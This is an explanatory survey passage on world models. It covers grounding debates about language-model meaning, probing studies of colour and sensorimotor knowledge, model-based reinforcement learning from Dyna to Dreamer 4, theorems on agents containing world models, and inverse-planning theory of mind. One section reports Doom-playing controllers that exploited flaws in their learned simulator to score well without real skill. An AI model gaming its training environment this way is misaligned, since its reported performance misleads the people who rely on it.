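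The obstacle also probably has little to do with text. A robot with excellent eyesight would fail in the same way unless something it saw revealed *M*. The theorem shows that finitely many observations cannot settle every question about infinitely many cases, and people learn languages despite the same limit.

### Meaning without reference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, accept that the octopus has never seen a coconut, but deny that this leaves its words without meaning, because people understand "justice", which nobody can point at, and "perpetual motion machine", which cannot exist.

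They argue that reference does not fix the meaning even of words for ordinary objects. A country could make its postage stamps out of clear glass, sell them only online, or issue stamps bigger than a house for very large parcels. Someone who had never imagined such things would still recognize them as stamps, because a stamp is roughly whatever one pays for and attaches to a letter to get it delivered. According to this view, called conceptual role theory, the meaning of "stamp" lies mainly in its relations to other concepts, such as payment and delivery. For example, when credit cards were invented, nobody had to learn separately that they could buy stamps with one.

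A language model could learn these relations because human concepts shaped the text it reads. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out the law of gravity from the movements of the Moon. They also cite a result that a record of one changing quantity is sometimes enough to reconstruct the behaviour of a whole physical system with many changing parts. So it is hard to judge by reasoning alone how much of human thought could be recovered from text, and they regard how much a language model does recover as an empirical question. They concede that reference is part of the conceptual role of some words, that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, and that models that have also learned from images match human judgements better.

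Defining meaning by relations alone is a problem because the same relations can fit different things. For example, a table of the distances between ten towns is enough to draw a map, but the mirror image of that map fits the table equally well. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that indefinitely many networks of concepts could be coherent, so something has to pick out the one that applies to our world. They allow that words such as "and" may be an exception, because the rules for using "and" seem to give its whole meaning.

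*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects even that exception, arguing that literal meaning requires intentions of a kind that language models lack. Piantadosi and Hill had already offered an answer. A language model's internal states cause its sentences, and they think the model probably does some implicit planning as it writes. If this is right, the model's words express something inside it, although whether that counts as an intention depends on how strictly "intention" is defined.

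### How a vector could refer to a glass

Unlike Piantadosi and Hill, Coelho Mollo and Millière agree with the critics that words need a tie to the world, but they argue that a language model's vectors can have one. They take their account from philosophers who tried to explain how brain states can be about anything.

According to these philosophers, a state needs a suitable causal connection with the thing it represents. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. But smoke cannot misrepresent fire, and a representation must be able to be wrong. So the state also needs a history that gives it a function. Evolution selected certain neurons in the visual system for detecting edges, so one that fires when there is no edge is in error.

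A language model is causally connected to things through people. Glasses break in front of people, people write about it, and their sentences shape the model's vectors. Most people's connection with enriched uranium is just as indirect, yet they can talk about it. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar argument by Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), who note that people can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community that has passed his name down. A model trained on that community's writing may be able to refer to him too.

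Harnad's zebra example suggests that these comparisons leave out the first-hand concepts on which second-hand ones are built. Someone who learns about uranium from a book has already handled metals and felt heavy things. Coelho Mollo and Millière grant that language models have no such direct contact to build on, but answer that people get many of their concepts from others who also got them second-hand. That is true, but all of those people also had some first-hand concepts. The uranium case shows that a particular word can refer without direct contact, not that all of a speaker's words could.

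It is harder to show that a language model has the job of getting the world right than to show that it has a causal connection to the world. In the first stage of training, its only job is to predict the next token. If a character in a story says that the Moon is made of cheese, a model that predicts "cheese" has done that job. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that human feedback changes this. The raters who compare the model's answers are told to prefer truthful ones, among other things, so a false statement about the Moon now counts as a failure. On their view, the model has thereby acquired the job of getting the world right, so its states can misrepresent the world.

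They think a model without this training can acquire such a job for a single prompt. For example, a user might list several colour names with the numbers screens use to display them, then ask for the numbers for "cyan". The colour itself determines whether the answer is right.

The argument about feedback has a gap, because a rater who cannot check an answer will reward whatever sounds true, so the training may give the model the function of pleasing raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a system can represent things while often being wrong about them, as a nervous animal does when it keeps fleeing from predators that are not there, but this does not help to decide which function the model has. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees with them that only the connection between a representation and the world matters here, but argues that they have not solved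 the problem.

Adding images does not settle the question either. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything its owner sees, hears, feels and does from birth. A neural network trained on millions of such recordings would connect the word "glass" with the look and weight of glasses. But it would still have only recordings, and its task would still be to predict the next few seconds of them. This resembles Searle's reply about the robot, although Searle drew a much more pessimistic conclusion. The recordings would still contain far more information about the world than text does, and today's captioned photographs and videos fall somewhere in between.

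*Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?* (2026) takes the middle position that text does provide grounding, but that this grounding is mediated and therefore imperfect. A person who has already learned about the world can talk about it sensibly from a closed room, and the paper suggests that a language model may be in a similar position because it has acquired part of our world model from our sentences. Part of the paper's argument is that systems probably have similar internal models if they behave alike in similar surroundings. The Chinese room directly challenges that inference, so a follower of Searle would not accept it without evidence from inside the network.

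### How much of the world text records

Experiments cannot decide between Searle's view and that of Coelho Mollo and Millière, since both sides could accept any answer a model might give. Researchers can, however, measure how much of people's knowledge about things reaches a learner through text.

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) measured this for colour in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*. People see orange as closer to red than to green. A standard chart called CIELAB gives every colour a position in three dimensions, so that the distance between two colours matches how different they look. In an earlier survey, 51 people had named each of 330 colour samples. The researchers took the 18 most common names and averaged the CIELAB positions of the samples given each name. They took the vectors for the same words from BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three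 text-only models from around 2019. To keep the context constant, they put every colour word into the same 366 sentences, such as "the skirt is red".

One test ranked every pair of colours by how close they are on the chart and by how similar their vectors are, then compared the two rankings. The measure of agreement is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. At their best layers, BERT reached 0.24 and ELECTRA 0.23, which is modest but more than chance would explain, and the agreement disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. A much simpler method, which only counts the words within three places of a colour word, reached 0.17, so plain statistics about neighbouring words contain some of the order of the colours.

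The modest correlations are better evidence than the other test, whose results looked more impressive. In that test, the researchers fitted a linear formula that converts vectors into positions on the chart and tried it on samples it had not seen. After subtracting what the formula could explain with shuffled colours, it accounted for 76% of the variation with BERT and 78% with ELECTRA. But simple word counts gave 70% to 72%, and the unseen samples mostly had the same names as the samples used for fitting. The formula could therefore do well by learning where each colour word belongs, even if the vectors contained no order of their own.

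Later models could do more when given a few examples. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 some colour names with their RGB codes, and it produced good codes for colours it had not been shown. It also learned to use words such as "left" and "north" in a small grid made of text characters, and could still do so when they rotated the grid.

People write much more about colours than about leg movements. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared the ratings that people and models gave to about 4,400 English words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Of the 18 scales, seven measured qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Six measured how far people experience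 it through a given sense, and five how far they experience it through actions of a given part of the body. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, in four rounds each. When they asked how much "you" experience something, they got replies that the model had no body, so the final wording asked about human beings.

Because people do not agree perfectly with one another, the researchers tested whether a model agreed with an individual person less than another person did. On the seven general scales, they found no evidence of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the movement scales, and all six of these involved GPT-4. Its ratings correlated with average human ratings at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions of the hand and arm. The failures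 were thus a matter of degree, at least for the best of these models, which date from 2023.

GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, and GPT-3.5 on text alone. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision, and how closely a scale related to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement between scales. The figure for Google's two models was 26%. Images may well have helped, but the models also differed in ways that the companies have not disclosed. DeepSeek-V3, a later model that takes only text, performed about as well as GPT-4, so training on images cannot be the only way to improve.

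Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the especially poor results on movement. People may seldom describe their movements in writing, or knowledge of movement may depend on having a body more than knowledge of colour does. The researchers cite studies of people blind from birth, who learn much of what sighted people know about colour by hearing others talk about it. Richer descriptions or recordings of movement should narrow the gap if the first explanation is right, but a model would have to act in the world to close it if the second is.

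## From 1990: agents that learn a model of their surroundings and plan with it

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from its own experience instead of from text or recordings of other people's. It is guided by a reward, a number that measures how well it did. A robot that fetches glasses from a cupboard might get +1 for each glass it delivers and −5 for each one it breaks. The program's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward. Later rewards are usually discounted, so a reward that arrives *t* steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number slightly below 1.

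A robot that learns by trial and error doesn't need hand-written axioms about cupboards, but it may break many glasses before it learns to be careful. Oh (2026) notes in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* that real trials in robotics and driving can be slow, expensive or dangerous. Model-based reinforcement learning reduces the number of real trials. The agent uses them to learn a transition function, then practises inside that model, where mistakes cause no damage. It can also reuse the model for other tasks. A robot that learned how the cupboard door swings while taking glasses out can use that knowledge when asked to put them away.

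### Dyna: act, update the model, rehearse

Richard Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990), described a simple program, Dyna, that tries out actions in an internal model, as Craik thought animals might. It repeats three steps:

1. Act: take an action in the real world, and learn from the result.
2. Update the model: record which state and reward followed that action.
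3. Rehearse: pick a state and an action, look up the result in the model, and learn from it as if it had just happened. Do this *k* times before the next real action.

One version of Dyna learns by keeping a table of values Q(s, a). Each is an estimate of the total discounted reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting well afterwards. After every real or rehearsed step, the program changes one entry:

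Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here *r* is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available there. The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one, and α sets how much of that gap to close.

Suppose a robot moves on six squares, with A, B and C in the top row and D, E and F below them. It starts at A, and reaching a glass at F earns a reward of 1. α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and every value starts at 0. On its first trip the robot happens to go right, right and down. The first two moves change nothing, since they earn no reward and lead to squares whose values are still 0. After the last move, the value of going down from C is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Both moves from A still have a value of 0, so when the robot is back at A, it has no basis for choosing between them.

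The robot now rehearses with its model, which contains the three moves it has made. If it picks "right from B", the value of that move becomes 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225. If it then picks "right from A", that value becomes 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.225), or about 0.1. The robot now prefers to go right from A and will walk straight to the glass, after one real trip. Without rehearsal it would need two more trips to reach the same value for A, because information moves back only one square per trip.

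Sutton tested this in a maze on a 6-by-9 grid. With 100 rehearsed steps for every real one, the program was generally following the shortest path by its fourth trip. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter from the textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto, gives figures for a similar maze. The first trip took about 1,700 steps regardless of how much the program rehearsed. Without rehearsal, the program then needed about 25 trips to get close to its best performance. With five rehearsed steps per real step it needed about five trips, and with 50 it needed three.

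Rehearsal reduces the number of real steps an agent needs but requires more computation. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey from 1996, compared the methods on a grid with 3,277 states. Plain Q-learning took 531,000 real steps to find the best policy, and Dyna took 62,000. But Dyna made about 3.1 million updates to its table, nearly six times as many as Q-learning. A variant called prioritized sweeping, which rehearses the steps most likely to change a value instead of picking at random, cut the real steps to 28,000 and the updates to about a million. The extra computation is worthwhile if a computer can update the table much faster than a robot can take a real step.

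The model can also be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that one wrong entry in the model may lead the 2026 textbook's simplest version of Dyna to reinforce a wrong value many times. Sutton tested the effect of a wrong model by changing the maze after the program had learned it. When he blocked the short path and opened a longer one, the versions with Q-learning found the new path after about 800 steps. Their model predicted a reward that never came, so acting on it exposed the mistake. When he instead opened a shortcut and left the old path alone, ordinary Dyna never found the shortcut. It was missing from the model, so rehearsal only reinforced the longer route. Sutton then gave each action a bonus that grew with the square root of the time since the program had last tried it. With this bonus the program found the shortcut, but in a maze that never changes, the bonus wastes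 steps.

### A model learned from pixels

Dyna's table worked because a maze has a few dozen states. A camera can produce far more images than any table could list. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber replaced the table with neural networks in a paper called *World Models*, the same title as the later survey. Their agent had three parts:

- The encoder compresses each video frame into a latent state *z* of 32 numbers. It learns by trying to reconstruct the frame from those numbers.
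- The memory is a network that keeps a running summary *h* of what has happened so far. It predicts the next latent state as a probability distribution, P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ), because the same action can have different results.
- The controller chooses the action with one simple formula, aₜ = W[zₜ hₜ] + b, where W and b are adjustable numbers.

Nearly all of the system's adjustable numbers were in the model, with about 4.3 million in the encoder and 422,000 in the memory. The controller had only 867. The encoder and memory learned from 10,000 runs of random play, without information about rewards. An evolutionary method then trained the controller by trying many variants and building on the ones that scored best.

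The first test was a racing game in which the agent saw the track from above. Solving it required an average score of 900 over 100 races. With only the encoder's output, the controller wobbled, missed sharp corners and averaged 632. A more complex controller raised this to 788. The original simple controller averaged 906 when it also received the memory's summary, compared with 838 for the best earlier entry on the public leaderboard. The summary contained enough information about what was likely to come next that the agent could drive without simulating possible futures.

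For the second test, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the model. The game was a scene from the shooter Doom in which the player dodges fireballs thrown by monsters. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the paper, explains that the memory now also predicted whether the player would die in the next frame, so it could replace the whole game during training. The controller practised in this "dream" and then played the real game. The best controllers survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, well above the 750 needed to solve the task.

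### MuZero: predicting only what planning needs

An encoder that has to reconstruct every frame spends much of its capacity on things that don't matter, such as the pattern on a wall. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, does not reconstruct anything. It learns three functions:

- Representation turns the observations so far into a latent state s⁰.
- Dynamics takes a latent state and an action, and gives the next latent state and the reward.
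- Prediction takes a latent state and gives the probable best moves and the value, which is the reward still to come.

MuZero chooses a move by applying the dynamics function repeatedly to build a tree of possible futures, exploring mostly the promising branches. To train the functions, it feeds them the actions it took in a stretch of past play and adjusts them so that the predicted rewards match the real ones, the predicted values match how things turned out, and the predicted moves match those the tree search favored. Training does not require the latent state to resemble a board or a screen.

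The 2026 survey *World Models* notes that MuZero performed at a superhuman level in several difficult domains without being given an explicit model of their rules. MuZero learns to predict what matters for reward and does not reconstruct images, so its model can omit details that other tasks need. If a robot were trained this way to fetch glasses quickly, its latent state might leave out whether the floor was wet, which it would need to know if asked to mop. Joint-embedding prediction, a later method for learning from video, also avoids reconstructing images but does not depend on a reward.

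### Dreamer and the diamonds

Dreamer, a series of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues began in 2019, kept the reconstruction and trained the policy on imagined experience. Oh gives the equations for this type of model, in which *x* is what the camera shows:

- hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) updates the memory from the previous moment and action.
- zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) infers the present latent state from the memory and the new image.
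- ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ) guesses that latent state from the memory alone.
- x̂ₜ ~ p(x̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ) reconstructs the image.

The sign ~ means that the model samples from a probability distribution. If a cat walks behind the fridge, *x* no longer shows it, but *h* can still carry the information that the cat is there.

In outline, the first three versions of Dreamer trained this model by reducing the sum of two errors at each moment:

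−ln p(xₜ, rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) + KL[q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ)]

The first error is large if the model gave a low probability to the actual image and reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the guess from memory was from the state the model inferred once it had the image. Both are necessary, because a model trained only on the first error could learn latent states that describe each image perfectly but are impossible to predict, while one trained only on the second could make every latent state the same, which would be easy to predict but useless.

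The policy then trains without images. Starting from a moment of real experience, it picks an action, the model updates its memory and predicts the next latent state and reward, and the process repeats. Another network, the critic, estimates the reward that would come after the imagined sequence ends. Training makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the critic estimated, and less likely if it led to less.

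The best-known test was to obtain a diamond in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and make tools from them. A player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, make a stone pickaxe to mine iron, and make an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds. This takes an experienced person about 20 minutes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that the third version, DreamerV3, was the first algorithm to learn to do this without human recordings or a series of lessons. All the agents the researchers trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at the game's 20 steps per second. The researchers also blocked the learning signal from either rewards or reconstruction while the model was being trained. Dreamer depended mostly on reconstruction, so predicting the picture helped it, even though MuZero could do without it.

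A robot could not safely spend 58 days blundering about a kitchen. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, therefore gave Dreamer 4 only recordings: 2,541 hours of video of people playing Minecraft, with their mouse and keyboard actions. The agent could not practise in the game at all. Its training had three phases:

1. A network learned to compress the video, and another learned to predict the next compressed frame from the past frames and actions. In the basic form of this training, the second network receives a noisy version *z̃* of the frame and has to recover the clean one, with error ‖ẑ − z‖². To generate a new frame, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in four passes.
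2. The model learned to predict the players' actions and whether they had completed a task.
3. The policy practised inside the model. Training favoured actions that turned out better than the critic expected, but penalised the policy for moving too far from the way people played.

Dreamer 4 then played 1,000 hour-long games. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier agent had obtained a diamond after learning from recordings alone. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3, a network already trained on images and text, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. An earlier OpenAI agent, trained on 270,000 hours of video, rarely got beyond making sticks.

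Imagined practice clearly helped, but Dreamer 4 did not plan the whole route to a diamond by itself. The researchers gave it a fixed sequence of tasks that led there. It also discounts rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step, so a reward 1,000 steps away, or 50 seconds of play, counts for only about 5% of its value, and a typical route to a diamond takes 24,000 steps.

Hafner and colleagues also tested the model separately from the policy by having a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. That earlier model tended to add large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4's model had a context of only 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed into something else.

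The model learned most of this from video without action labels, and needed much less data to learn what each button does. When the researchers kept the labels for only 100 hours of the recordings, the model retained 85% of the benefit of having them all, according to one measure of how well predicted images match real ones. In another test, they supplied labels only for the ordinary part of the game world, and the model retained 76% of the benefit in two other regions with different scenery and materials.

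### Compounding errors and flaws in the model

Two problems affect all agents that practise in a learned model, as well as video generators and language models used as simulators. One is that errors compound, as they do in Cyc's long arguments. If each step is 98% accurate and errors are independent, the chance that 50 predictions in a row are all correct is only about 36%. In Minecraft, 50 steps last two and a half seconds. For a 90% chance of getting all 50 right, the model would need about 99.8% accuracy per step.

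The real figure can be better or worse. Some errors disappear, since a glass predicted to slide a millimetre too far still falls off the table. Others grow, because a wrong prediction becomes the input for the next one and may describe a situation unlike anything in the training data. The 2026 survey lists compounding errors among the field's persistent problems. Agents can limit the damage by imagining only short sequences, starting each one from a real observation, and using the critic to estimate the rewards that come later. Hafner and colleagues also added slight noise to the past frames in Dreamer 4's model, which made it less sensitive to small mistakes in its own output.

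The other problem is that training a policy inside a model tends to favor plans that the model overestimates. Suppose 100 plans would each earn 10 points, and the model's estimates are wrong by up to 3 points in either direction. The plan with the highest estimate will probably seem to be worth almost 13, but only because the model overestimates it the most. Searching through more plans makes this worse.

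Ha and Schmidhuber saw an extreme case in their Doom experiment. Some controllers learned to move in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. With very little randomness in the model, the controller survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the simulation, close to the maximum of 2,100. In the real game it lasted 193, about as long as a player making random moves. Making the model's predictions more random helped, because tricks that relied on a precise flaw no longer worked reliably. The controller that did best in the real game survived about 1,100 steps there, after averaging only 918 in its more random simulation.

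Dyna can often correct an overoptimistic model because it tries its plans in the real world. An agent that learns only from recordings can't test its plans this way, which is one reason Dreamer 4 had to stay close to human play. Hafner and colleagues also avoided training its model on recordings selected for success, since a model trained mostly on successes would predict success too often.

### Whether a capable agent must have a model

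Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model suggested avoiding these problems by training the policy directly, without a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent trained this way still learns a model, which is contained in its policy.

Their theorem applies to a world with a finite number of states, each of which the agent can reach from any other, and with transition probabilities that never change. The agent has at least two actions and sees the whole state. Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences, and the depth *n* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent need not be perfect. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its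 failure rate. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose a cupboard door sticks, and a robot's pull opens it with probability 0.3. If the robot fails at a rate of 0.1 on goals up to depth 11, the bound on the error in its model's estimate of that probability is 0.22, which is too loose to be useful. At depth 101, the bound is 0.07. Agents that can achieve longer goals, or that fail less often, must therefore contain a more accurate model.

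The proof shows how to extract the model by giving the agent goals and watching what it does, without looking inside it. The examiner lets the robot choose a red or green button to press before pulling the door ten times. With red, the robot succeeds if the door opens at most *r* times, and with green, it succeeds if the door opens more than *r* times. The first button it presses shows which outcome it treats as more likely.

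The examiner repeats the question with *r* equal to 0, 1, 2 and so on. A perfect agent presses green while *r* is 2 or less, because the door will probably open more than *r* times, and switches to red at 3. This switch means the chance of the door opening is between about 26% and 35%. With 100 pulls instead of ten, the range would narrow to between 29.6% and 30.6%. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, so the error also depends on δ.

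Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of this procedure on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. This suggests the result does not depend on the theorem's strict assumptions, at least in a very small world.

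The bound is weak for rare events. If an accident has a probability of one in a thousand, then at depth 101 with a failure rate of 0.1, the permitted error is nearly five in a thousand, so the theorem does not rule out an agent that treats the accident as impossible. Yet critics often have unusual situations in mind when they say that AI lacks common sense.

The theorem's assumption about long goals is also difficult to satisfy. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, proved that an imperfect deterministic agent that looks only at the present state cannot keep any fixed failure rate below 1 as goals get longer. They therefore certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. For the cupboard door, with the same depth and failure rate as before, their bound is about 0.03 instead of 0.07. But their algorithm needs the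 true probability before it can issue a certificate, so it is suited to testing agents where that probability is already known. A certificate for the cupboard door also doesn't show that the agent can predict other transitions, such as what happens when a glass falls.

Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that the policy contains the information. Richens and colleagues state that it does not prove that the agent uses a model to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense.

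The theorem does not extend to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues proved separately that if an agent cares only about the state immediately after its next action, its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities, even if the policy is perfect. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. It would pull the door rather than push it whether pulling worked 30% or 90% of the time. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a version of the theorem that requires only a low average failure rate, and also finds that purely short-sighted goals do not require an accurate model.

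The original proof also leaves out worlds that the agent can see only in part, such as any real kitchen. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to such worlds and to agents that choose some actions at random, provided that the failure rate is below one half. Under this extension, even an agent that sees nothing must contain a model of the world if it meets the standard, because the goals refer to the true state of the world and the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a blind agent could perform perfectly without knowing anything about its surroundings. Cifuentes adds that the proof gives the agent unlimited time, so it can reach the right state by wandering at random, and that the result might no longer hold if delays counted against the agent.

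## From the 2000s: programs that infer what others believe and want

Predicting what the woman at the front door will do next requires more than a model that predicts how a glass falls. She might walk to the table, the sink or the broom cupboard, depending on what she wants and believes. A camera cannot record her wants or beliefs, but her movements are evidence of both. Since the 2000s, researchers have written programs that infer what people want and believe from what they do.

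### From an action back to a goal

A planning program starts with a goal and works out which actions would reach it. Inverse planning starts with the actions and works out which goal would explain them. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, assume that every step has a cost and that the other agent usually takes the cheapest route to its goal. The probability that it takes action *a* when it has goal *g* is:

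P(a | g) ∝ exp(β · V(a, g))

V is minus the expected cost of taking that action and then continuing to the goal. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be scaled to add up to 1. β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. If β is 0, the agent moves at random, and if β is 2, the agent is about seven times as likely to choose a move as an alternative that takes one step more.

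Bayes' rule then reverses the direction of the inference:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) · P(goal)

Suppose the woman is coming back from the door, and an observer thinks she is equally likely to be heading for the table or the sink. She takes a step that has a probability of 0.8 if she wants to reach the table and 0.3 if she wants to reach the sink. Multiplying each by 0.5 gives 0.40 for the table and 0.15 for the sink, so the probability that she is heading for the table is 0.40/0.55, or 73%. After a second step with the same probabilities, the figures are 0.32 and 0.045, and the probability of the table rises to 88%.

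Baker and his co-authors tested whether people reason like this. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through a maze with three marked goals and a wall, which sometimes had a gap. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. When the dot went around a wall with a gap, they gave a lower rating to a goal it could have reached more quickly through the gap. The same path around a solid wall did not lower their rating of that goal.

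When the model allowed the agent to change its goal on the way, its predictions correlated with participants' average ratings at 0.97. With one fixed goal, the correlation was only 0.82, because the model had to treat every change of direction as a mistake. But a simple heuristic, that the dot is probably heading for whatever it last moved towards, reached 0.96. It failed mainly on a few trials in which the latest step was ambiguous but the earlier path was not. The model's lead over the heuristic was somewhat wider, 0.95 against 0.91, when participants saw a longer path and then judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. Inverse planning thus explains some judgements that the heuristic cannot, but people could have judged the goal in most of these mazes without it.

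*Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended the method to social goals, such as helping another agent up a hill or getting in its way.

### Beliefs as a second unknown

The maze models assumed that the agent knew where everything was, so they could not represent Sally's mistake about her marble. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) removed this assumption by treating the agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a POMDP, the agent sees only part of the state, assigns probabilities to the rest, and plans its actions using those probabilities.

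In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He sees the Korean truck in the near spot, walks past it and around a building, finds the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had probably expected to find the Mexican truck, although that truck was never in the scene.

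For a single action, the model's calculation is:

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) · P(new belief | percept, old belief) · P(percept | situation) · P(old belief, desires, situation)

The rightmost term gives how likely the observer initially considers each combination of belief, desire and situation. Moving left, the next terms give the probability of what the student would see, what he would then believe, and what he would do.

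An observer has to infer beliefs and desires together because each affects what an action reveals about the other. Suppose the woman is equally likely to have heard the glass break or not, and she now walks to the table. If she wants her water, she does this with probability 0.9 if she heard nothing and 0.1 if she heard the crash, so an observer who knows she wants water can be 90% sure that she heard nothing. But if she wants a newspaper that is also on the table, she walks there with probability 0.9 in either case. An observer who considers the two desires equally likely can be only 64% sure that she heard nothing.

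The researchers compared the model with the average judgements of 16 people in 73 food-truck scenarios. The model's correlation with those judgements was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. The correlations fell to 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs in a version where the student always knew the trucks' locations. A formula based only on the direction of movement, with weights fitted to people's answers, did about as well as the full model on beliefs, at 0.77, but worse on desires, at 0.62.

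A second experiment separated the models more clearly. Participants could not see the food carts and had to infer their locations from the path of someone who could see them. The full model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the movement formula, which had 48 fitted weights. The researchers had not designed the model for this task, so its success is better evidence that people use something like it.

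### She thinks that he thinks

Suppose the woman's son was in the kitchen when the glass broke. If she heard the crash, she may expect him to hide the pieces, because she thinks he believes she doesn't know about the glass. To predict what he will do, she needs a model of him that includes his model of her.

An interactive POMDP represents this by including other people's minds in the state. As Zhang, Jin and colleagues explain in *AutoToM* (2025), a person reasoning at level *l* has beliefs about a combination of the state of the world, the other person's belief at level *l* − 1, and the other person's goal. At level 0, a person has beliefs only about the world. The observer in the food-truck model is at level 1, since the student does not think about who is watching him.

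Each level multiplies the possibilities. If the glass is either whole or broken, and every probability is a multiple of 10%, the woman's belief about the glass has 11 possible values, from 0% to 100% sure that it is whole. Her son has to assign probabilities to 22 combinations of the glass's state and her belief, which he can do in about 44 million ways. To reason about what he thinks she thinks, she would have to consider each of those ways together with each state of the glass, or about 89 million combinations.

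This count leaves out goals, and the program must also work out what a person would do in each case. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best plan for even one POMDP agent is intractable in general. Programs therefore stop after a few levels or consider only a handful of possible beliefs at each.

### When people do not act rationally

The main objection to all these models is that people don't choose their actions this way. They act out of habit, forget what they were told a minute ago, and put off things they want to do. The parameter β allows for mistakes, but only as random slips that become rarer as the loss from them grows, whereas real mistakes often follow a pattern.

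The woman might have heard the crash and still walk to the table because she always leaves her water there. If habit raises the probability of this from 0.1 to 0.6, an observer who knows she wants water should be only 60% sure she heard nothing, but a program that assumes she plans sensibly will still put the probability at 90%.

Almost any behaviour can look rational if the assumed goal is complicated enough. A man who goes back five times to check the stove might want to check it five times, or might want to check it once and not trust his memory. Baker and colleagues recognized in 2009 that infinitely many goals can explain any behaviour, and their models limit the problem by giving complicated goals a low probability in advance.

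The experiments do not answer the objection because they compared the models' inferences with what observers concluded about moving dots. The dots had no real beliefs or desires, so the experiments could not test whether the observers were right. A high correlation shows that people expect others to be roughly rational, but that expectation could often be wrong. The 2017 study also excluded five of its original 78 scenarios from the analysis because they did not fit the assumption of rational behaviour, so it provides little evidence about how people interpret someone who is acting strangely.

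### Learning to predict other agents

Another approach is to learn from examples how agents behave, whether or not they behave sensibly. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, did this with a system called ToMnet, made of three neural networks:

- The character network reads records of what an agent did in the past and summarizes them as a vector. This might capture which object the agent prefers or how far it can see.
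- The mental-state network reads what the agent has done so far in the present episode, together with the character vector, and produces a second vector.
- The prediction network uses both vectors and the current state to predict what the agent will do next.

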